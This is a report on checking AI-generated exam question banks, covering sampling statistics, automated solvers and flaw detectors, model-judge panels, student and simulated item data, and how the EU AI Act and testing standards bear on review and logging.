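It helps to ask reviewers for something that is harder to produce without doing the work, such as their own answer before they see the key. Review times are then more useful for checking the workload than individuals. If a department's median review time falls from three minutes to 40 seconds in the week before an exam, the deadline is a likelier cause than carelessness, and whoever set the deadline can still move it.

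## Whether sampling, automatic checks and student results can replace reading every question

A department that can't spare 200 hours to read a bank of 3,000 items has three options that take less staff time. It can read a random sample, have software check every item, or wait and use students' answers to identify the bad ones.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of the items in a large bank is faulty. The chance that a randomly chosen item is sound is 1 − p, so the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the fault rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5 percent of the time, we solve

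(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer reads n random items and finds no faults, the department can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n.

Sixty clean items give weaker assurance than most people would expect. The upper bound on the fault rate is still 3/60, or 5 percent, which would mean 150 faulty items in 3,000. Lowering the bound to 1 percent, or 30 faulty items, takes about 300 readings, which is 20 hours of work at four minutes each.

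The true number of faults may be far below the bound, but a sample from even a good bank will often contain a fault. If only six of the 3,000 items are faulty, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 47 percent of the time, and a single fault raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, or 47 items. Sampling can help a department decide whether to use a bank, but any faults outside the sample remain.

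The sample also has to be random, because the first 60 items may cover only one topic or come only from an early prompt. Even a random sample provides little information about a small group of items. If 100 of the 3,000 items came from one bad prompt, a sample of 300 will include about ten of them, and finding no faults in those ten can't rule out a fault rate of 25 percent in that group.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty item they read. If their detection rate is d, a faulty item in the sample shows up only with probability d, and the bound becomes

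p ≈ 3/(n × d)

With 300 clean readings and a detection rate, d, of 60 percent, the bank could contain 50 faulty items instead of 30. At 31 percent, the rate at which Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers caught conceptual errors, it could contain 97. Planted faults can give a rough estimate of d. But if all the reviewers share a misconception, d is zero for the faults they miss because of it, and the bank could contain any number of those faults however many clean readings there are.

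### Reviewing a template instead of its output

When a program generates items by filling in a template, a reviewer can confirm every item's key by checking the formula that calculates it, which sampling finished items can't do. Suppose a template for the disease-test item varies three percentages: the share of people who have the disease, the share of those people who test positive, and the share of healthy people who test positive. The program calculates the key from these percentages, so if the formula is correct, the key is correct for every item.

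The reviewer still has to think about awkward values. Suppose the template uses the percentage of healthy people who test positive as a distractor, because some students will pick it. With the original figures, that distractor is 9 percent and the correct answer is about 9.2 percent, which rounds to 9, so the item would show the same option twice. A program can reject every combination of values that produces matching options, but only if someone thinks to include that check.

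If 30 templates produced the whole bank of 3,000 and each took 20 minutes to check, the review would take ten hours.

Checking a prompt for a language model doesn't guarantee correct answer keys in the same way. The prompt is still worth reading, because one bad instruction can spoil hundreds of items, but the department also has to sample or check the items it produces.

### Software that solves the item

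The most direct automatic check is to have software answer each question without seeing the answer key, then compare its answer with the key. An ordinary program can do this for calculations, but most other questions require a language model.

This method finds errors, including in existing exams. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well language models reason about statistics, using 73 multiple-choice questions from three exams. Before scoring the models, the researchers checked by hand every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys in a high-school exam, one of which listed two sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions that the models failed were hard, depended on a picture, or referred to another question that the models hadn't seen. Disagreement with the key therefore justifies checking a question, but isn't enough to justify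 changing it.

The method can also miss many defective items. Moore and Diana describe a study of clinical pharmacology questions that flagged an item when two models gave the same answer and that answer differed from the key. The published percentages imply that this caught 6 of 17 defective items and wrongly flagged 5 of 70 sound ones. About 14 percent of the unflagged items were therefore defective, compared with 20 percent of all items before the check.

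A solver won't catch a wrong key if it makes the same mistake as the writer, and language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Better solvers will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for another good model to notice.

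Isley and colleagues' exam system used the same model, o3-mini, to write questions and to check the answer keys. A solver from a different developer would be better, and a calculation better still where one is possible.

How a department handles split votes also matters. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. So in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some model in the minority had the correct answer. Majority voting discards that answer. Sending every split vote to a person would keep it, but reviewers would have more questions to check.

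### Detectors for badly written items

Other tools look for known flaws in how a question is written. *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (2024) introduced SAQUET, an open-source program that checks multiple-choice questions against 19 criteria. The flaws it looks for include a correct answer that is noticeably longer than the others, "all of the above", distractors nobody would choose, and grammar that gives away the answer. Some checks are simple text rules, and others use a language model.

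SAQUET's developers tested it on questions from chemistry, statistics, computer science, the humanities and healthcare, and reported an accuracy of over 94 percent. Moore and Diana explain why this figure makes SAQUET look better than it is. Checking 271 questions against 19 criteria took 5,149 yes-or-no decisions, and human experts had marked a flaw in only 356 of them. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 93 percent of the time. SAQUET's list of flaws matched the experts' exactly for only 38 percent of the questions. Moore helped develop SAQUET, which makes the criticism more credible.

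SAQUET does well on flaws that are visible in the text. Researchers often measure this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real flaws that the tool flags. SAQUET scored between 0.91 and 1 in every subject for "none of the above" as an option, but between 0 and 0.46 for questions with more than one correct answer. The latter scores are rough because there were only 12 such questions, but having more than one correct answer is one of the flaws that harm students most.

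Moore and Diana found a similar pattern in a dental study that used GPT-4, an older model. GPT-4 detected all seven duplicate questions but only one of six wrong or missing answers and one of 23 off-topic questions.

None of SAQUET's 19 criteria covers a wrong answer key, so the disease-test item might well pass all of them. A department that uses a flaw detector still needs a person or another tool to check the answers.

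Having software repair the flaws it finds risks introducing new flaws or changing what a question tests. In one experiment that Moore and Diana review, three models rewrote questions from a test for language models. The share with at least two flaws fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but the flaw detector also found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions. All these counts came from the same detector, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a smaller study of 20 economics questions, 17 of the rewritten questions had no flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

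### Panels of model judges

Some systems ask models for an overall verdict instead of a list of flaws, and use several models so that they can correct each other. One is Campus AI, a study app that writes practice exercises from course material that students upload. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of models rejects about 36 percent of the app's drafts before students see them.

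Eight experienced teachers of Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level courses in American high schools, then judged 446 exercises that had passed the panel.

| Teachers' verdict | Share of 446 exercises |
|---|---|
| Good | 86.5% |
| Confusing | 5.6% |
| More than one valid answer | 3.6% |
| Factually incorrect | 2.2% |
| Irrelevant | 2.0% |

These results are decent for practice exercises, where a bad one loses a student a minute or two, but they would be poor for an exam. Incorrect exercises and those with several valid answers make up 5.8 percent, which would be about 174 items in a bank of 3,000.

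Only 37 of the exercises had more than one teacher's verdict, and the teachers' agreement on these was a kappa of 0.54. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two teachers each call 80 of 100 exercises good. If they assigned those labels at random, they would both say "good" 64 percent of the time and both say "not good" 4 percent of the time, so they would agree on 68 exercises. If they agree on 85, chance would account for most of that agreement, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. In the Campus AI study, different teachers could plausibly have put the share of good exercises several points higher or lower.

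The teachers saw only exercises the panel had approved, so their verdicts can't show how many good exercises the panel rejected, or how much worse the drafts were before filtering. Beauchesne and colleagues could find out by mixing some rejected exercises into the next review without telling the teachers.

Adding more judges to a panel helps less than it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Because the models tended to fail on the same sentences, Kohli used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges they were worth:

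effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation of errors)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / 4.13). At that correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9 percent of the time. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so an answer that differs from the majority may be defensible. Judging sentences also differs from judging exam items, most of which have a definite answer. Still, a department shouldn't treat agreement among nine models as if nine colleagues had worked through the item separately.

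In Chen and colleagues' system, a model drafts an item and then criticizes it in the role of a hostile reviewer. The system also turned earlier feedback from a commercial AI evaluator into 44,844 rules and inserted relevant ones into each new prompt. The same evaluator passed 97.8 percent of the 9,074 items in the final production run. This is a sensible way to use feedback, but the pass rate can rise either because the items are better or because they suit that evaluator.

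Judges from other developers re-scored a sample. They accepted between 96 and 100 percent of the multiple-choice items, close to the original evaluator's 98 percent. For fill-in-the-blank items, the original evaluator accepted 96 percent, while the three new judges accepted 67, 87 and 99 percent. The two stricter judges mostly objected that the answer key omitted acceptable answers. Students who wrote one of those answers would lose marks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 97.8 percent is the share of items that passed one check, and that nobody has yet tested these items with students.

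### Learning from a testing programme's past decisions

A testing programme with a large item bank can train a model on its own history. Maeda and Lu did this with the Smarter Balanced items. One part of their model processed the item's text, and another processed a short critique of the item written by a small language model. The training labels are better than most because the programme had tried out 86 percent of the items on students, so a rejection can reflect how students answered as well as what reviewers thought.

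The model gives each item a risk score. Its AUC was 0.80, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. It did better in mathematics (0.86) than in English (0.72), perhaps because it was not given the reading passages that many English items depend on. A user can make it more or less strict by changing the risk score at which it flags an item. The table applies the published rates to a bank of 3,000 items, assuming that 34 percent of them should be rejected, as in the original data.

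| | Standard setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged | 653 | 918 |
| Good items flagged | 376 | 1,148 |
| Bad items not flagged | 367 | 102 |
| Hours to read all flagged items | 69 | 138 |

On the strict setting, the model catches 90 percent of the bad items, but someone would have to read two-thirds of the bank. Maeda and Lu point out that strictness makes more sense when drafts are easy to produce, since a department can throw away flagged items without reading them. The department would have to generate about 9,600 items to keep 3,000, and about 11 percent of those it kept would still be bad.

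Discarding every flagged item would also make the exam easier, because the model gave higher risk scores to harder items. The model flagged only 27 percent of the items that the programme had rejected over bias, sensitivity or accessibility, so most of these would stay in the bank.

A more basic gap is that the researchers left the answer keys out of the training data, so the model can't distinguish the disease-test item with B as its key from the same item with C. It may learn that items on conditional probability are often faulty, but it can't detect whether this one is.

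A model trained on reviewers' past decisions will also copy their mistakes. If reviewers rarely noticed that a reading passage assumed knowledge of one country's sports, the passage was labelled as good in the training data, and the model learned to accept others like it. Pretesting corrects only some of these labels, because a programme has to look for differences between groups to find such errors.

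Even good labels may not be enough to train a reliable automatic check. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model on about 40,000 verdicts from their evaluator. The first version wrote perfectly formatted verdicts but caught only 8 percent of the items the evaluator had rejected. After the researchers gave it more failing examples and the evaluator's reasoning, it caught 63 percent, but 85 percent of the items it rejected were ones the evaluator had passed. The smaller model had 14 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

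All these checkers can miss faults without anyone noticing, because people normally look only at the items the software flags. Moore and Diana recommend that experts also review some unflagged items. If 300 unflagged items chosen at random are all sound, and the experts would have caught any fault, then by the sampling rule at most about one in every 100 unflagged items is faulty.

### What students' answers can add

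Isley and colleagues ran the largest test of AI-written exams in real courses. Their main comparison covers 91 American college classes with 1,686 students. In 71 of the classes, students answered ten AI-written questions based on their own course. In the other 20, all statistics classes, they answered ten questions from an Advanced Placement practice exam written by experts.

The study describes no step in which an instructor reviewed the questions. Instructors supplied the course material and chose whether to set the exam as homework or in class. They didn't know whether the questions came from AI. Apart from the researchers' design of the system, the AI judge was the only quality control. The results are therefore directly relevant to whether automatic checks can replace educator review.

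| | AI-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,208 | 478 |
| Questions answered correctly | about 60% | about 39% |
| Average discrimination (item response theory) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest reliability of a ten-question exam, on average | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The AI questions were easier than the experts' questions but separated stronger from weaker students about as well. This is encouraging, especially since the best models are now much better than the one tested. But the results aren't fully comparable, because the AI questions covered many subjects while the expert questions covered only statistics, and classes weren't assigned to the two exams at random.

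The results are much less informative about individual questions. The average class had 17 students, so few people answered any one AI question, although some classes shared an exam. Expert questions had about 200 answers each on average, because the statistics classes all drew on the same 24 questions. To handle the small numbers, Isley and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information across questions, which pulls estimates based on few answers towards the average. This probably partly explains why none of the AI questions had low discrimination, while 8 percent of the expert ones did.

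The model also assumed that every question has positive discrimination. If a question had a wrong key and its true discrimination was negative, the model could have given it only a low positive value, and pooling would have raised that value further. So the study is good evidence that the AI questions were sound on average, but it could easily have missed a few wrong keys.

### Why one class says little about one item

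Suppose 60 percent of a class of 30 answer an item correctly. The standard error of that figure, which measures how much it would vary from one similar class to another, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.09

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from about 42 to 78 percent, so the item could be fairly hard or fairly easy.

Estimates of discrimination are even less certain. The table shows approximate 95 percent intervals for an item that 60 percent of students answer correctly and whose measured discrimination is 0.20.

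| Students | Share correct | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42% to 78% | −0.17 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| 300 | 54% to 66% | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 0.14 to 0.26 |

With 30 students, the same result could come from an excellent item or from one with a wrong key. False alarms are also common. If all 20 items on a quiz have a true discrimination of 0.20, about three will still show a negative value in a class of 30, and the teacher will look for faults that aren't there.

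A severe fault can show up in a small class, though. With C as the key, the disease-test item had a discrimination of −0.71 among ten students, with a 95 percent interval entirely below zero. A teacher should look at an item with a value like that, but results from a small class can't reveal items that are only mildly bad.

Teachers can combine results from several classes or years if the question did not change, which a version history can confirm. Ten classes of 30 students give 300 answers, which is enough to be useful.

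Pretesting a whole bank takes more students than most institutions have. To get 300 answers for each of 3,000 items, a department needs 900,000 answers, or 45,000 students if each answers 20 trial items. National testing programmes can manage this, but even California's bar exam included 165 items that nobody had pretested.

### Simulated test takers

If real students are scarce, language models could take the test in their place, but how well this has worked so far depends on what the simulated answers are for.

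Simulated students are moderately useful for predicting question difficulty. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had models play students at four levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", on questions from the American national mathematics assessment. The difficulty estimates from these answers separated questions that real students found easy from those they found hard, with AUC scores between 0.77 and 0.90.

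Medical items are harder to predict. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used items from the licensing exams for American physicians and physician assistants. Their best predictions had rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.49 with the real difficulties, where 1 means exactly the right order. Most of the useful information came from asking models which of two items was harder. Having models answer the items as if they were candidates added little. Claude Opus 5, a stronger commercial model, did about as well when simply asked to rate each item's difficulty. However, an exam board can run the smaller models on its own computers without sending secret items to an outside company.

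Simulations are much worse at estimating discrimination, the statistic most likely to expose a wrong key. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 793 Cambridge reading questions whose real discrimination was known. Asking models to predict it directly worked barely better than guessing. Treating the models as test takers and calculating discrimination from their answers gave a rank correlation of 0.23 with the real values. This correlation came mainly from differences between strong and weak models, since telling a model to answer like a weak student didn't reliably make it do so.

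Weak students are also missing from *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026). Song and Hong took a Korean survey in which 6,245 adults had rated how well they could do 14 things on a computer or phone, such as sending a file. They then gave a model 1,300 invented profiles with the same mix of age, education, region and sex, and asked it to answer the survey as each person.

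Real people chose the lowest rating in 14 to 22 percent of their answers, depending on the device, while the simulated people chose it in fewer than 1 percent. Among real people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86 percent gave the lowest rating to every computer skill, but none of the simulated people with matching profiles did. Changing the instructions, reversing the order of the ratings and adding more personal detail didn't restore the low ratings.

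The simulated answers looked excellent on a common measure of reliability, at about 0.94. A developer who relied on them would have decided that the survey needed harder items, when the real answers showed that it needed easier ones too. The survey asked people to rate their own skills, so the exact gap between simulated and real answers won't carry over to exams. But simulated exam answers also need to include realistic weak ones. If none of the simulated students is really lost, a distractor that would attract a third of the weakest students will seem not to work, and a teacher may replace it unnecessarily.

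Simulated answers could help a department decide which items to read first or spread easy and hard items across exams, but they don't establish that an answer key is correct.

### Forty hours for 3,000 items

Suppose four colleagues can each spend ten hours reviewing a new bank of 3,000 AI-written items. At four minutes per item, they have time for 600 readings. The bank has 150 items for a final exam, 850 for graded quizzes and 2,000 for practice.

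First, two models from different developers answer every item without seeing the key, and a program looks for duplicates and repeated options. The software flags an item if either model disagrees with the key or the program finds a problem. Suppose this flags 100 of the quiz items and 200 of the practice items. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher.

| Part of the bank | Items | What happens | Readings | Hours |
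|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final exam | 150 | Two people separately read every item | 300 | 20 |
| Quizzes, flagged | 100 | One person reads each item | 100 | 6.7 |
| Quizzes, not flagged | 750 | One person reads a random 60 | 60 | 4 |
| Practice, flagged | 200 | The department discards them | 0 | 0 |
| Practice, not flagged | 1,800 | One person reads a random 60 | 60 | 4 |
| Planted faults | | Reviewers meet 20 among the real items | 20 | 1.3 |
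| Corrected items | | A colleague checks the new version | 60 | 4 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 600 | 40 |

Half of the review time goes to the 5 percent of items that are in the final exam, where a wrong key does the most damage. The two readers answer each of these items before they see the key. If each reader misses 20 percent of the faults, independently of the other, both will miss about 4 percent. They will miss more if they share a misconception. People read all of these items, whether or not they are flagged.

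The department throws away the flagged practice items because replacing them takes less work than reading them. Some will have been good, and many may have been among the harder ones, so someone should check that the remaining items still cover the difficult topics.

Suppose the reviewers find no real faults in either sample of 60 and catch 16 of the 20 planted ones. Their detection rate is then 80 percent, so the upper bound on the fault rate is 3 / (60 × 0.8), or about 6 percent. There could still be about 47 faulty items among the 750 quiz items and about 112 among the 1,800 practice items. If the reviewers do find a fault, the department should be able to use the log to identify the prompt and model that produced the item, and can spend some of its last four hours reading others from the same source.

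The colleagues could instead spend all 40 hours on one random sample of 600. If they found no faults and had missed none, they could be confident that the whole bank had at most about 15 faulty items, which is a far better bound. But the sample would include only about 30 of the 150 exam items, and the other 120 would go to students unread. The single sample is the better choice for a department that only wants to judge the bank as a whole, but a department that has to give a final exam should choose the plan in the table.

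The plan leaves no spare time if the software flags more quiz items than expected. Reading 200 flagged items instead of 100 would take another 6.7 hours. The department could find the time by discarding half of them unread or by skipping the second reading of 100 exam items. It should choose between these options before the software flags any items, while nobody is working to a deadline.

Students' answers can then help identify faulty questions. The department can calculate the final exam's item statistics before it releases the scores, and recheck any item with clearly negative discrimination. On quizzes, a button for reporting problems may reveal a wrong answer key sooner than the statistics would, because only one student needs to work out the right answer and report the error.

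The plan leaves 2,430 items in use that no person has read, 690 for quizzes and 1,740 for practice. Nobody should sign off on these. The bank can mark them "checked by software only" so that a teacher who later wants to use one in a final exam will know to solve it first.

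## Whether law and professional standards require review and records

The department in that plan decides which items to read, who signs off and what to log. In the European Union, the law will remove some of these choices for certain AI systems. The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use.

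From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require human oversight and automatic logs for AI that scores exams. It probably requires neither for AI that only writes the questions, although the Commission's draft guidelines leave this open to dispute.

### Which assessment systems are high-risk

An annex to the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education. One entry covers AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission interprets that entry.

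The guidelines separate summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve. Only systems that contribute to a summative result are high-risk. Software that proposes scores for a quiz is therefore high-risk if the quiz counts towards the final grade, while software that comments on practice exercises isn't. A feedback tool can become high-risk if teachers are also meant to use its reports when deciding grades.

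The Commission reads "institution" broadly, to include private schools and adult education. It's less clear whether the word covers a professional body that examines candidates without teaching them, such as the State Bar of California. If it doesn't, some of the highest-stakes exams would fall outside this entry.

### Who must oversee and who must log

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a school that uses it.

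| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

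In the official text on the European Commission's website, *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where they must identify the people who verified a match. For exam scoring, a log of inputs, scores and times might therefore satisfy the article without showing which teacher confirmed a score or what the teacher changed.

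*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of this kind don't meet the article's requirements when people and AI work together. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles or failed oversight, and a list of the system's outputs records neither. The point about failures is a good one, and a teacher who confirms 300 AI scores in ten minutes would be an example of failed oversight. The legal point is weaker, because Article 12 asks for traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", which doesn't obviously include the teacher's actions.

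Six months is also a short time in education. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which sets out the provider's duty, and *Article 26*, which sets out the deployer's, both require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. Suppose an AI system scores an exam in January and the school deletes the logs in July. A student who loses a university place in August can no longer find out how the system reached the score. That period would hardly be appropriate if the school's own appeals were still open, but the Act leaves the school to decide. Kaplan's contract with the State Bar, by comparison, set a minimum of four years.

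The duty is also limited to logs that the school or the provider controls. If the software runs on the provider's servers, the school may hold no logs, so it would be wise to settle access to the provider's logs in the contract before a student complains.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override the system's output or stop the system, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a compliance summary. None of this requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, and an overseer who is aware of automation bias can still miss a wrong score.

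Article 26 more directly addresses the sceptics' complaint about teachers who have 24 seconds per item. It requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A teacher could reasonably argue that support includes enough time. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a school could argue that it decides how much time teachers get.

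The article also requires a deployer to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. A student would therefore learn that AI had helped score an exam, which they wouldn't learn from an internal log. But if question generators aren't high-risk, the article gives the student no right to learn that AI wrote the questions.

### Why a teacher's approval doesn't settle the matter

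According to the Commission, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a teacher has to approve everything it produces. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a person doesn't change that purpose. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so a provider can't also use that oversight to avoid the classification.

A provider can still claim an exemption for a listed system under Article 6(3) if the system does one of four things:

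- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

For example, the teacher's role can help show that a task is preparatory. But the Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about them. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies.

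### Where a question generator fits

The draft's education examples don include a generator of complete exams, so readers have to infer its status. The simplest argument is that a generator isn't on the list at all, because the Commission describes evaluation as appraising a learner's knowledge and skills against a standard, and a program that writes questions from a syllabus doesn't appraise learners.

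This is less certain given one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks a teacher's exam for grammatical errors, ambiguous wording and inconsistencies with the rubric. That tool doesn't appraise students either, yet the Commission places it within the high-risk use and then exempts it. If a tool that checks an exam needs an exemption, it's hard to see why one that writes the whole exam wouldn't.

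The checker qualifies because it improves completed human work. It doesn't change the core content, difficulty or educational intent, and the teacher makes the final decisions. A generator can't use the same exemption because it supplies the content and sets the difficulty, and there is no completed human-written exam to improve. The same problem arises when one model writes an exam and another checks it, as in several of the systems described earlier.

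Even a tool that checks human work might not qualify for this exemption. Reporting that the disease-test item had the wrong key would look like ordinary quality assurance, but correcting the key changes students' scores, and the Commission expects an improvement not to alter the position of the people affected. It would be perverse to exempt a tool that corrects punctuation but not one that finds wrong keys, so the final guidelines should address this.

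An exam generator is more likely to qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks. The European Commission also gives the example of a tool that suggests questions and topics to an educator, who then assesses whether a learner is ready for a particular level of education. The Commission exempts this tool because its output informs the educator's method and doesn't decide the learner's level. An exam generator is likewise used before the assessment begins and makes no recommendations about any particular student.

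The two cases differ in how much the educator still has to do. An educator who uses suggested questions to judge a learner's readiness can drop a bad question halfway through and weigh the answers as a whole. In a written exam, the questions and answer key are fixed, so an error in the key directly affects the score. The Commission says a preparatory task must have very little potential to affect the assessment that follows, and a task that can produce a wrong key for a final exam may not meet that requirement.

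The table sets the Commission's examples beside the most likely extensions of them.

| What the software does | Probable status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scores exams that count towards a final grade | High-risk | Commission's example |
| Gives feedback on practice work only | Not high-risk | Commission's example |
| Checks a teacher's exam without changing its substance | Exempt | Commission's example |
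| Suggests questions for judging a learner's readiness | Exempt | Commission's example |
| Writes a complete exam for a teacher to approve | Probably unlisted or exempt | Inference |
| Writes a rubric that a teacher then uses to score | Uncertain | Inference |
| Writes the exam and rubric, then scores the answers | High-risk as a whole | Inference from the rule on combined systems |

Rubrics are harder to classify than questions because they set the standard for the evaluation. In the disease-test example, the teacher did the scoring with each rubric, but the rubric's wording determined whether Ana could earn a point for her sound method.

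The last row has stronger support. When several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the duties by selling the question writer and the scorer as separate modules that pass work to each other. A generator that only exports a document, which a teacher then scores by hand, is much easier to treat as a separate system.

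This scheme has a gap for multiple-choice tests. An ordinary program can compare students' answers with the key, so no AI evaluates the students. But if AI wrote the key, a mistake in it changes scores just as a mistake by an AI scorer would.

Personal data can also change the answer. A generator that works from a syllabus doesn't profile students, but one that designs each student's graded exam around a prediction of that student's weaknesses might. If it does, and the use is on the list, it would lose any exemption.

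The Act could also apply to analyzing edit logs. The Commission exempts a tool that looks for anomalies in teachers' grading if a person investigates what it finds. But AI systems for managing workers are a separate high-risk category, so a school that bought an AI tool to appraise its reviewers from their logs might have to meet all these duties, including telling staff beforehand. A spreadsheet that counts edits isn't an AI system, so the Act wouldn't apply to it.

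### Dates and unfinished guidance

The high-risk duties for these uses were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them. Some of the amended provisions have applied since 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and the new date for systems on the high-risk list is 2 December 2027.

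Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the EU market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A private college could therefore keep using an unmodified AI scorer from 2027 without these duties, while a state school that counts as a public authority would have until 2030 to make the same scorer comply.

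One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only a quality management standard for providers of AI systems, so providers still had no official standard for what an adequate log contains.

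The guidelines are also still a draft. The European Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), but none seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission notes that even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also warns that its examples aren't exhaustive and may change.

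Some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

Whether or not a question generator is high-risk, its provider has separate transparency duties, chiefly to mark the generated text as AI-made in a form that software can detect. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A mark could help an exam board find out where a draft came from, though it may not survive retyping. The marking requirement doesn't oblige anyone to check the answer key.

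### What the testing profession expects

Professional standards cover exam questions much more directly than the AI Act does. The best-known American set is the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, published jointly by three associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists. Under the 2014 edition, test developers should document how they wrote, reviewed, tried out and selected items. If experts review the items or scoring criteria, developers should also record the reviewers' qualifications, relevant experience and demographic characteristics, and the instructions and training they received.

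These expectations don't depend on who or what wrote the first draft, so they apply whether or not a generator "evaluates" anyone. They also cover rubrics. The State Bar of California had no written criteria for choosing its panelists, so it would have had trouble documenting that part of its review well.

The Standards do not require an edit log. A developer could describe its procedure and reviewers in a technical report without keeping each item's edit history. The Standards are professional guidance, not a statute, and they apply most directly to standardised tests, so a teacher isn't expected to publish a technical report for a classroom quiz.

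### Whether the duties should reach exam content

The e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice about the Commission's consultation, suggests that using AI to draft content may raise different questions from using it to make or support decisions about learners. The association encouraged people who work in assessment to give the Commission evidence of how they use AI, and invited assessment organisations to consider whether the draft examples reflect practices such as item generation.

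One practical argument for keeping drafting tools out of the high-risk category is that the Act regulates systems by their purpose, but the same generator can write both practice worksheets and final exams. If the provider had to meet every high-risk duty because of the exams, the burden would also fall on teachers who only wanted worksheets. Some would probably switch to a general chatbot, leaving the school with fewer records than before.

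The argument for wider duties starts from the Commission's reason for regulating AI in education, that it "may determine the educational and professional course of a person's life". Exam content can do this as well as scoring can. A wrong answer key affects everyone who takes the item, whereas an isolated scoring error affects one student, and a teacher may approve the key without anyone having worked out the answer. On this view, it makes little sense to require logs for the program that applies a rubric but not for the program that wrote it.

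This second argument is right about the harm, but the high-risk duties would be only a partial remedy. They could have made it harder for California to use AI-drafted questions without the people in charge knowing. They wouldn't have required a second expert, time to make corrections or a pretest, which the February exam needed more. A log could comply with Articles 12 and 26 even if the item it recorded had the wrong key.

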